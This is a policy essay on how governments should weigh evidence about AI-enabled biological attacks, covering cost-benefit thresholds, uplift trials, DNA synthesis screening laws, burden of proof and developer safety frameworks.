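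Even a forecaster with an excellent record can habitually exaggerate remote dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives an answer below 1%. The second overestimates the probability of every very rare event, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Telling the two apart with confidence would take on the order of 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and a trillion with another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such forecasts to justify limits on people's freedom, because the citizens who live under those limits are owed an explanation.

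The objection applies less strongly to biological attacks, because analysts can use evidence from past plots, natural epidemics and laboratory trials, and a trial can directly test part of the claim. But analysts are close to the position Narayanan and Kapoor describe when they estimate intent. Righetti's highest estimate of how many capable people would attempt an attack is 100 times the lowest, and attacks are too rare to show which is right.

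An official often doesn't need a precise probability, though. A chance of 10% and a chance of 40% both justify the $1 billion measure, because both are above 5%. Unreliable estimates matter most when the bar falls inside the range that reasonable people would give. An official who accepts the values of L and r but turns the measure down is acting as if the chance were below 5%, even if they refuse to estimate it.

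Waiting for direct evidence can also be dangerous when a harm has no precedent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes in a row are statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, because even at that rate the chance of nine successes is about 5% (0.72⁹).

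Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is also a forecast about something unprecedented, so their doubts about such forecasts apply to it. If nobody can tell whether a restriction raises or lowers the risk, its known drawbacks are a reason not to impose it, but they are not evidence that the danger is small.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

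Under the break-even rule, the bar approaches zero as L grows. At $8.75 million a life, the death of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $70 quadrillion. A $10 billion measure that would avert a fifth of that loss would break even if the chance of extinction were only one in 1.4 million. Hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion danger, so a vivid enough story could justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs every earthly sacrifice.

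Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would avoid the problem, but Weitzman calls such cut-offs arbitrary. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore 1,000 separate risks just under that line, which together amount to a chance of almost one in 1,000. A better safeguard is to ask how the disaster would happen and how the measure would stop it. Many stories about extinction fail that test. Officials should apply the same scrutiny to remote chances that the measure itself might cause a catastrophe. If there is no evidence that the measure would either prevent a catastrophe or cause one, the huge numbers are no reason to prefer adopting it or rejecting it.

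Budgets also impose a limit. Weitzman counted about half a dozen possible disasters comparable to the worst climate change, and no society could give up 83% of its consumption for each of them. He wrote that his theorem did not mean spending everything on preventing climate change, and that officials have to judge case by case how far it applies.

Claims about AI and biological attacks don't depend on extremely small probabilities. After seeing Active Site's result, the median forecaster still put the chance of a human-caused outbreak with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.2%, or one in 500. That estimate may be wrong, and it includes outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI, but governments consider risks of about that size when they plan for floods and earthquakes.

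### Regulation has a tail of its own

A restriction on biological AI could delay a vaccine, a treatment or a better way of detecting outbreaks. In most years the delay might do little harm, but in a pandemic it could lead to a great many deaths. C should include this possibility, because even a small probability of it can change the result.

Suppose the $1 billion measure also brings a 0.1% chance each year of delaying a vaccine long enough that a million people die. This adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $8.75 billion. The total cost becomes $9.75 billion, which raises the bar from 5% to 49%. The 0.1% is invented, and nobody has good evidence for the true figure. But an official who counts rare, catastrophic attacks and leaves out rare, catastrophic delays to medicines will set the bar far too low.

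Weitzman raises the same issue for climate policy, asking how to compare the worst outcomes of warming with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power. The answer depends on the remedy. Checking a customer's identity before shipping synthetic DNA is unlikely to delay a vaccine for long, while barring most biologists from the best models might. Officials can reduce the risk of delay by exempting vetted researchers.

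### Where the different views agree

All sides can accept a measure that pays for itself even if the AI claim is false. If the measure brings other benefits worth B a year, such as better protection against natural outbreaks, the bar becomes (C − B) ÷ (rL). With B at $0.9 billion, the bar for the $1 billion measure falls from 5% to 0.5%, and with B at $1 billion it falls to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such policies, which help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. People who trust the forecasts, or who give extra weight to catastrophe, have even more reason to support them.

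For other measures, a range is often enough. Suppose officials agree that the chance of the claim being true is between 2% and 30%, a range invented for this example, and that L is between the reviewing experts' $17.5 billion and the $400 billion mean. A measure that averts a fifth of the loss would save between $70 million and $24 billion a year on average. The measure is worth taking under every estimate in these ranges if its full annual cost is below $70 million, and under none of them if the cost is above $24 billion. Counting catastrophic losses double would raise the upper limit to $48 billion. Between the limits, the decision depends on which estimates officials believe and how much weight they give to the worst case.

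Gathering evidence before taking an irreversible step also has wide support. Casper and colleagues want governments to make studying AI risks their first regulatory objective, while Narayanan and Kapoor want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. In the invented example of the open-weight model, waiting for the trial was worth $0.8 billion more than publishing at once, so a government could have spent up to that amount on the trial and still come out ahead. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Waiting without a trial was worth $0.8 billion less than publishing at once, so the case for a delay depends on having a study under way that could change the decision.

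## Should costlier measures need stronger evidence?

Both sides in the debate over evidence-based AI policy accept that costlier measures need stronger evidence. The break-even rule has the same implication, since the confidence officials need rises in proportion to a measure's cost. The two sides disagree about where the evidence will come from. Some researchers want governments to hold off on far-reaching rules until the science improves. Others reply that it won't improve unless governments make AI companies study and disclose more. Even well-founded measures can take years to put in place. The case for screening DNA orders predates chatbots, and the White House first tied screening to research funding in April 2024, but the current policy won't take full effect until October 2027.

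### A high standard for far-reaching rules

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Casper and colleagues quote his view that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". They also quote members of Congress who opposed the bill because they saw "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models, including harm from weapons.

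In the same year, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, put the position more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that the risks addressed by "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". A permanent ban on open-weight models would clearly be such a policy, because companies and researchers would reorganise their work around it, whereas a grant for a laboratory trial commits a government to very little.

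The history of AI biorisk claims gives this view some support. An official who banned open-weight models in 2023 would have relied on demonstrations with no comparison group. Specialists have also overestimated what novices can do, as virologists did when they forecast the results of the Active Site trial.

The 17 researchers also set four milestones: a list of AI risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a list of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues accept the aims but call the milestones "unworkably vague". They point out that a public database of AI risks, which arguably meets the first milestone, existed before the article appeared. Vague milestones are a practical problem because an official who would rather not act can always say the research is incomplete.

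### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what AI developers can do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because the less anyone knows about a risk, the more officials can learn by making developers test for it and report the results.

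Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year and would save $20 billion a year if a claim about AI is true, but nothing if it is false. Officials should adopt it only if they are at least 50% confident in the claim, so at 30% confidence they should turn it down. If a study could establish for certain whether the claim is true, there is a 30% chance that it would confirm the claim and officials could adopt the measure for a net gain of $10 billion a year. The study is therefore worth up to 0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion a year.

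Even at 1% confidence, the study would be worth up to $100 million a year, enough for about 50 trials like Active Site's. Its value peaks at $5 billion when confidence is at the 50% bar. At 70% confidence it falls to $3 billion, because officials would already be acting and the study could only help by showing that they didn't need to. Real studies are worth less than this because they seldom settle a question, but they can still be worth well more than they cost, even when the evidence is far too weak to justify a restriction.

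Developers have reasons not to produce this evidence voluntarily. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. An AI company that runs an uplift trial and finds a large effect creates such a document, which it could have avoided by not running the trial. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers with such a trial. Requiring every developer to assess the risk would remove the advantage of not investigating it.

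Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules, including registration of the most powerful models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one.

They also distrust some of the people who call for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same argument to delay regulation, and in 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." *A Path* had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to technology companies that the article did not list. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because researchers had measured the deaths from smoking by 1965, whereas deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks are still a forecast. Ties to industry are a reason to check arguments closely on both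 sides, since some of the most alarming findings about AI and biology come from companies that build or test models.

The bigger weakness in Casper and colleagues' case is that they assume process rules impose little burden. They say, fairly, that a registration rule would at worst cause some companies unnecessary paperwork. But requiring a laboratory trial of every model before release would also be a process rule, and it could keep a model off the market for a year. A rule's burden and how easily officials can reverse it are better guides to the evidence it needs than whether it counts as process or substance.

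Developers may also fear that disclosure will lead to tougher rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. But officials could misread that information. Companies measure uplift against different baselines, so a regulator could easily punish the developer that used the more demanding test.

### What should count as evidence

In the month of his veto, Newsom asked three scholars, including Li, for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave that advice the following June, without endorsing or opposing any particular bill.

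Bommasani and colleagues argue that officials can act before anyone has observed harm. In medicine, policymakers often give priority to randomised trials. The science of testing AI is much less mature, so they would also accept modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence. By this standard, a risk model like Righetti's would count as evidence about biological attacks, although its estimate of how many people would attempt one is far less certain than a trial result.

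They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", which includes requirements to publish safety information, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. Much of this overlaps with the process rules that Casper and colleagues want, so the two sides now nearly agree on the cheaper measures. Harm reports would be less useful for biological attacks than for common problems, because attacks are rare. Officials could still learn from near misses, such as users who repeatedly sought dangerous help.

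Requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome measures also eases the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report 2026, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Officials can fund studies and require disclosure now and delay restrictions until the evidence is stronger, but they still need to know when it is strong enough.

### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment settles that question beforehand by naming a result and the action that will follow from it. In 2025 the National Academies, the scientific body that President Biden's 2023 order had chosen to study AI and biology, recommended something similar to the US government. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, reproduces the recommendation. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute would continuously monitor biological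 datasets and AI capabilities. New data can give early warning of new abilities because AI models need good biological data to learn from. If a certain kind of data became available, the agencies would look for models that had gained a worrying ability from it and assess whether any they found could contribute to a weapon.

Every condition in this recommendation triggers more monitoring or assessment. The burden is low enough that officials could adopt it on weak evidence, but developers can't tell from it what will happen if an assessment goes badly.

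The conditions can also be hard to judge. One condition is the development of AI that could "predictably" generate a new virus able to reproduce. In August 2026, the journal Science published a successful effort to engineer new viruses that infect bacteria, not people, with AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether that meets the condition.

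A firmer commitment would specify the test, the threshold and the action. Suppose officials adopted Righetti's trigger, 10 more successes per 100 people in the laboratory, and judged each trial by its 95% range. The actions in this table are invented.

| Range for the gain from AI | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 10 points | No new restrictions before the next trial |
| Includes 10 points | Run a larger trial, and delay any open-weight release until it reports |
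| Entirely above 10 points | Require strong safeguards on every model this capable |

Active Site's trial, with a range from about 10 points worse to 7 points better, would have led to no new restrictions. A trial with only 10 people in each group would have such a wide range that it would almost always lead to a larger trial. A developer therefore couldn't clear a model with a tiny study that found no effect.

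Such a commitment is useful only if people keep to it. After consulting experts, Anthropic made one of its warning signs harder to trigger, and the later Mythos Preview result would have triggered the old version but not the new one. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to keep the ability to do so. If whoever makes the change publishes how past results would have scored under both versions, outsiders can judge whether the change corrected a flaw or was an excuse not to act.

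### Trials are slower than releases

Righetti writes in the METR post that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A team of four spent more than a year on the Active Site trial, and four frontier models launched while it ran. A rule that made each release wait for its own trial would delay models by many months, and some would be out of date before release.

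The main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of people who can organise them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark ($2.9 million) and more than another, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million). But the team also had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 participants. Righetti expects later trials to go faster now that somebody has done this once.

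He proposes running trials about every six months, while companies continue to use benchmarks for each new model. The trials would show whether the benchmarks are still useful for judging what people can do. One trial could cover several models, since most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward.

Under this plan, some models would be on sale for months before a trial tested them. Suppose a trial begins every six months and reports its results four months later. A model released just after one trial began would be on sale for almost ten months before the next trial reported. If the model were as capable as the AI in Righetti's scenario, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, those ten months would add about 10,000. If officials gave it a 5% chance of being that capable, they would expect about 500 additional deaths. Righetti thinks that a few months at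 a higher level of risk "may be tolerable if the likelihood of misuse is low".

That judgement assumes the developer can respond to a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can strengthen the filters, limit who can use certain functions or withdraw the model. Even then the release is only partly reversible, because users keep any instructions they have obtained.

After an open-weight release, the developer can do none of these things for the copies that other people hold. The added danger lasts until the model no longer gives anyone an advantage, perhaps because equally capable models would have become public anyway. A trial after publication could still lead officials to strengthen other defences, such as DNA screening, but it could not make the model safer. The trial therefore has to come before an open-weight release. In the meantime, the developer could offer the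 model through its own service, as in the invented one-year example, and publish the parameters if the result was reassuring.

Righetti makes the same exception for decisions that companies cannot reverse, and for cases where the danger between trials would be intolerable or the next trial is too far away. If officials feared that a new model could enable an attack within weeks, a trial result due in ten months would be of little use to them.

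Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti writes that recent filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. A company that started work only after a trial had found a danger would have to delay its product or leave it unprotected for those months. He therefore asks companies to decide separately when to start developing a safeguard and when it must work reliably.

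Developing a filter requires less evidence than turning it on. Development takes engineers' time but doesn't inconvenience users, so a high benchmark score is reason enough to start. Turning the filter on will block some legitimate scientists, so it requires stronger evidence of danger, or at least serious doubt that the model is safe. Early use does help the developer find and fix the filter's mistakes. Researchers complained that the biological safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the company loosened them in August 2026.

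### DNA screening has older grounds

Officials could see the case for DNA synthesis screening without any evidence about AI. The concern goes back at least to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised a virus, showing that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening from that point. In the mid-2000s private organisations developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

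AI gave the government a new reason to act on an old concern. In April 2024, as Biden's order required, the White House issued a screening framework that covered synthetic DNA and RNA and the machines that make them. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* quotes the framework's rationale, which describes screening as "an effective, targeted measure" against misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. If people later lose confidence in the AI claims used to justify screening, they may also lose interest in a measure that would be worth having without those claims.

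| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | The White House issues the framework |
| 26 April 2025 | Suppliers' duties are due to begin |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14292, which tells agencies to revise or replace the framework |
| August 2025 | Deadline for the new version passes |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the new policy, NSTM-6 |
| October 2027 | NSTM-6 takes full effect |

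Executive Order 14292 came nine days after the suppliers' duties were due to begin. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a federal web page on the 2024 rules, then carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace them. The replacement was 15 months late. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the White House biosecurity team, which had as many as 30 people under Biden, shrank so far that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. A White House official called the earlier policy inadequate and technically limited. Neither explanation for the delay involves doubts about the AI risk, so better trials would probably not have sped up the policy.

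NSTM-6 is stricter than the framework it replaces. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under NSTM-6, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening services that suppliers use, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must keep their screening records for at least eight years.

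According to NTI, scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to check what their staff buy.

The policy's main gap is that it applies only to people who take federal research money. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NIST's duties also depend on funding, and a future administration could rewrite the policy.

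*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening of synthetic DNA real progress, but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those measures would help in any pandemic, so there is a case for them even if the claims about AI turn out to be wrong.

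### The campaign for a law

In June 2026, AI company leaders signed an open letter asking legislators to close the gap by requiring screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that it was published on 3 June and that the other signatories included life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials. They begin by basing their case on a danger that experts recognised more than two decades ago, which allowed people with "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy" to sign it.

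AI companies had little to lose by signing, because another industry would bear the cost. If screening works, they can also argue that their own products need fewer restrictions. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, although their companies would have to comply. Many leading manufacturers already screen, so a law would mainly impose costs on their less careful competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes this industry support as one source of the policy's momentum and lists regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the risks.

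Congress is considering two bills that would go further than NSTM-6, and a third that would fund work on standards.

| Bill | Main purpose | Introduced | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Require all suppliers selling to people in the United States to screen | 29 January 2026 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 10197 | Improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in domestic and foreign trade | 31 August 2026 | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
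| H.R. 3029 | Have NIST research screening and help develop standards | 28 April 2025 | Passed by the House and sent to the Senate in July 2026 |

Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). It would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including foreign companies. Hopkins suggests that such a requirement could spread screening abroad, since suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. Courts could order individuals who violate the rules to pay up to $500,000 and companies up to $750,000.

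The bill's sponsors justify it by pointing to cheaper synthesis and the growing ability to design new genetic sequences. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the bill's text. A trial that found no uplift from AI would barely weaken their argument.

The likely cost is also modest. When the bill appeared, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) said many leading American biotech firms already met the bill's standards. The bill would allow faster checks for established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening. Because the extra costs are low and the bill has benefits that don't depend on AI, officials need very little confidence in the AI claim to satisfy the break-even rule.

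A law is harder to undo than an executive policy because Congress would have to vote to undo it. That is part of a law's appeal after the changes of the past two years, but it would also make mistakes harder to fix. S. 3741 deals with this partly by requiring the Commerce Department to review its rules at least every two years, twice as often as NSTM-6 requires. Congress would set the duty to screen, and officials could change the details as they learned more.

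H.R. 3029 is the least demanding of the bills and has advanced the furthest. The House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, a summary of the bill, describes research by NIST and a partnership with industry to develop standards, with no duty on suppliers to screen. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) records that the bill crossed to the Senate on 21 July 2026. Its progress fits the idea that low-cost measures that produce evidence are easier to justify, though it was also introduced nine months before S. 3741 and 16 months before H.R. 10197.

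PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows the House screening bill still in committee, and S. 3741 has not become law either. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. NTI hopes the next Congress will pass a merged bill early in its term.

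## Who should carry the burden of proof, and can officials check the evidence?

The burden of proof determines what happens when a test leaves it unclear whether a model is dangerous. If officials must show that the model is dangerous, it goes on sale as planned, but if the developer must rule the danger out, the model needs safeguards first. Anthropic and OpenAI both added biological safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule the danger out. American law demands less. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but let the developer set the standard of proof. A European code comes closer to putting the burden of proof on the developer. Under all of these rules, the developer holds most of the evidence, and outsiders can check only part of it.

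### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections than it had used before. Its reason, which Ho and Berg quote, was that the model's growing knowledge meant "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections. In the company's planning trial, the model's result was just under the company's limit.

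Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood that month, allowed a release with ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold. The model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if it was close to the threshold or if Anthropic could not tell how close it was. Models could meet this standard, since Anthropic had decided a few months earlier that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3.

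The protections include filters that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also added more than 100 controls against theft of the model's parameters. It accepted that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions, and it could loosen them if later tests showed the model didn't need them. Acting early also gave it time to improve the protections before it was sure it needed them.

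OpenAI's rule was worded differently. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which reproduces the main companies' thresholds as of May 2025, gives OpenAI's definition of "High" biological capability as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Under that wording, the model must have the ability, so doubt about whether it does is not enough.

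In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High, although it acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) called a release without comprehensive safeguards "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* recommends OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers.

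Ho and Berg reviewed the tests behind such decisions and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in adding new protections to Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. Their verdict depends on who carries the burden of proof. If Anthropic had needed to show that Opus 4 was dangerous, the same tests would have supported releasing it without those protections.

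### The same trial under each standard

Suppose officials consider a model dangerous if it raises beginners' success at a laboratory task by 10 percentage points or more. The table applies both standards to five invented trials, with 95% ranges calculated by the same formula as for Active Site's trial.

| People per group | Success without AI → with AI | Range for the gain, in points | If officials must show danger | If the developer must rule it out |
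|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% → 10% | −21 to +21 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 100 | 10% → 10% | −9 to +9 | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 20 | 10% → 25% | −9 to +38 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 100 | 10% → 25% | +4 to +25 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 1,000 | 10% → 25% | +12 to +18 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

With 20 people in each group, the two standards give opposite answers regardless of whether the model helped. A trial that small can rarely settle the question, so whoever carries the burden of proof loses. With 100 people in each group, a 15-point gain is statistically significant but still does not show that the true gain is at least 10 points.

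The burden of proof also affects which studies get done. A developer has a reason to pay for a large trial if it must rule out the danger, but to run a small one or none if it benefits from every unclear result. Developers are also better placed to do the work, because they have the model before release and can switch off its safeguards for testing. Officials usually need the company's cooperation to get early access or to test the model without safeguards.

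If regulators require developers to rule out danger with certainty, they will never clear a model, because no study covers every user and every kind of misuse. Requiring proof of the whole path to a weapon has the opposite problem, since regulators would never find a model dangerous. A workable rule has to specify whom the developer must test, on what task, and how large a gain from using the model is acceptable. AI companies have not agreed on these terms. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, considers it unclear which combination of evidence settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also notes that every company's threshold uses a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", which leaves the developer to judge how much help is too much.

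Officials can apply different standards to different measures. Under the break-even rule, a measure with a 5% bar goes ahead unless the evidence brings the probability of danger below 5%, which comes close to requiring the developer to rule out the danger. A measure with a 50% bar goes ahead only if the danger is at least as likely as not. Officials can therefore consistently require filters on a model that may be dangerous and refuse to ban it on the same evidence.

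### A stronger argument, but a weaker promise

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July puts the burden on developers more explicitly. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer whose model could help people with basic training make biological weapons "should make a strong argument" about the remaining danger, showing that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

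However, this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It does commit to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on such models. It expects to meet the recommendation too, but does not guarantee this. It reasons that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

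That concern is reasonable, but it makes the promise harder to enforce. If Anthropic considers the overall danger from the industry's models high, it may still justify a release partly by the risk that rivals' models already pose. It must then publish its view of the absolute risk, and if it relies heavily on this comparison, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the decision. In other cases, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the company's own argument is good enough.

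The new wording also changes what the evidence has to cover. The 2025 policy started from what a model could do, while the strong argument is about the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. A developer could accept that its model gives a large uplift but argue that its filters stop people from getting it. Officials would then need evidence about the filters, which few outsiders can collect.

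*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), for example, describes Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its filters for biological weapons had been off for contractors for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The danger was probably limited because the public wasn't involved, but anyone who had relied on the filters being on for every user would have been wrong throughout that time. Anthropic's policy requires it to report such departures from what it has described, and it did, but nobody outside the company could have found the gap first.

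### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can contribute to such harm is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

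A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests whether its models reach them and responds if they do. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state would have to prove the violation but not that the model was dangerous, and the developer never has to prove that the model is safe.

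SB 53 does not require uplift trials, but its definition includes a version of the internet-only baseline by excluding information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion depends on whether the information is available elsewhere, rather than on how much the model improves people's ability to use it. A model might give beginners a large uplift by teaching them to use public information far better than they could alone, and lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied.

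The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court would eventually have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and does not require uplift evidence either.

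The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The chapter's description of biological risk sets no minimum number of deaths and covers models that significantly lower the barriers to a biological attack or accident, or significantly increase the damage one could do. Before releasing a model, signatories must determine that the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, and explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code lists human uplift studies as one possible method, but companies may use others.

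| Rule | Biological danger covered | What the developer must show | Uplift evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with a weapon, leading to more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | That it has a published framework and follows it | Not required |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Not required |
| EU code | Significantly lower barriers to an attack or accident, or significantly greater damage | That the risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty | One of several accepted methods |

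When the evidence is ambiguous, a developer in California may release a model as long as its own framework allows it. Under the EU code, the safety margin counts against the developer, although the developer is the first to judge what is acceptable. All three sets of rules are aimed at large general-purpose models, so they largely leave out specialist biological design tools, which developers can train with far less computing power.

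Congress could override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft House bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the bill does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

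Senate negotiators have discussed a tougher draft from September, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It too would override state laws. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. A power to block unsafe models would make the burden of proof matter far more than it does under SB 53. After an ambiguous trial, the release would go ahead if the government had to prove the model unsafe, but not if the developer had to prove it safe.

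### Evidence that nobody can publish

Some evidence on biological risk is dangerous to share. A study that explained exactly how a model helped someone plan an attack would help the next person plan one. A SecureBio employee used this argument to defend the field in the comments on 1a3orn's 2023 critique of the evidence. The employee suggested that people who work on biological risk had based their views partly on evidence they couldn't share, so a critic who read only the published papers would underestimate their case. The employee also conceded that a researcher who has misread a secret example is still wrong, and that secrecy makes the mistake harder to catch.

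1a3orn agreed with much of this but objected to making laws on such a basis. 1a3orn argued that in a democracy, an organisation that wants a law because of something it cannot disclose is making an extraordinary demand, and that its reasoning, funding and public evidence must be beyond reproach. In 1a3orn's view, the organisation should explain how it thinks AI adds to the danger, state what evidence would change its mind, and claim no more than it can support. It should also invite trusted critics to work with it and pay them for doing so.

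Meeting these demands doesn't require revealing dangerous details. An official judging a trial needs to know how many people took part, what the comparison group could use, who graded the work and what result would have counted as alarming, none of which helps an attacker. Active Site published its success rates, methods and failures, and used harmless materials. Ho and Berg found that companies often leave out facts that seem equally safe to publish, such as how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and who carried out the adversarial testing. They concluded that fear of helping attackers was unlikely to fully explain these omissions.

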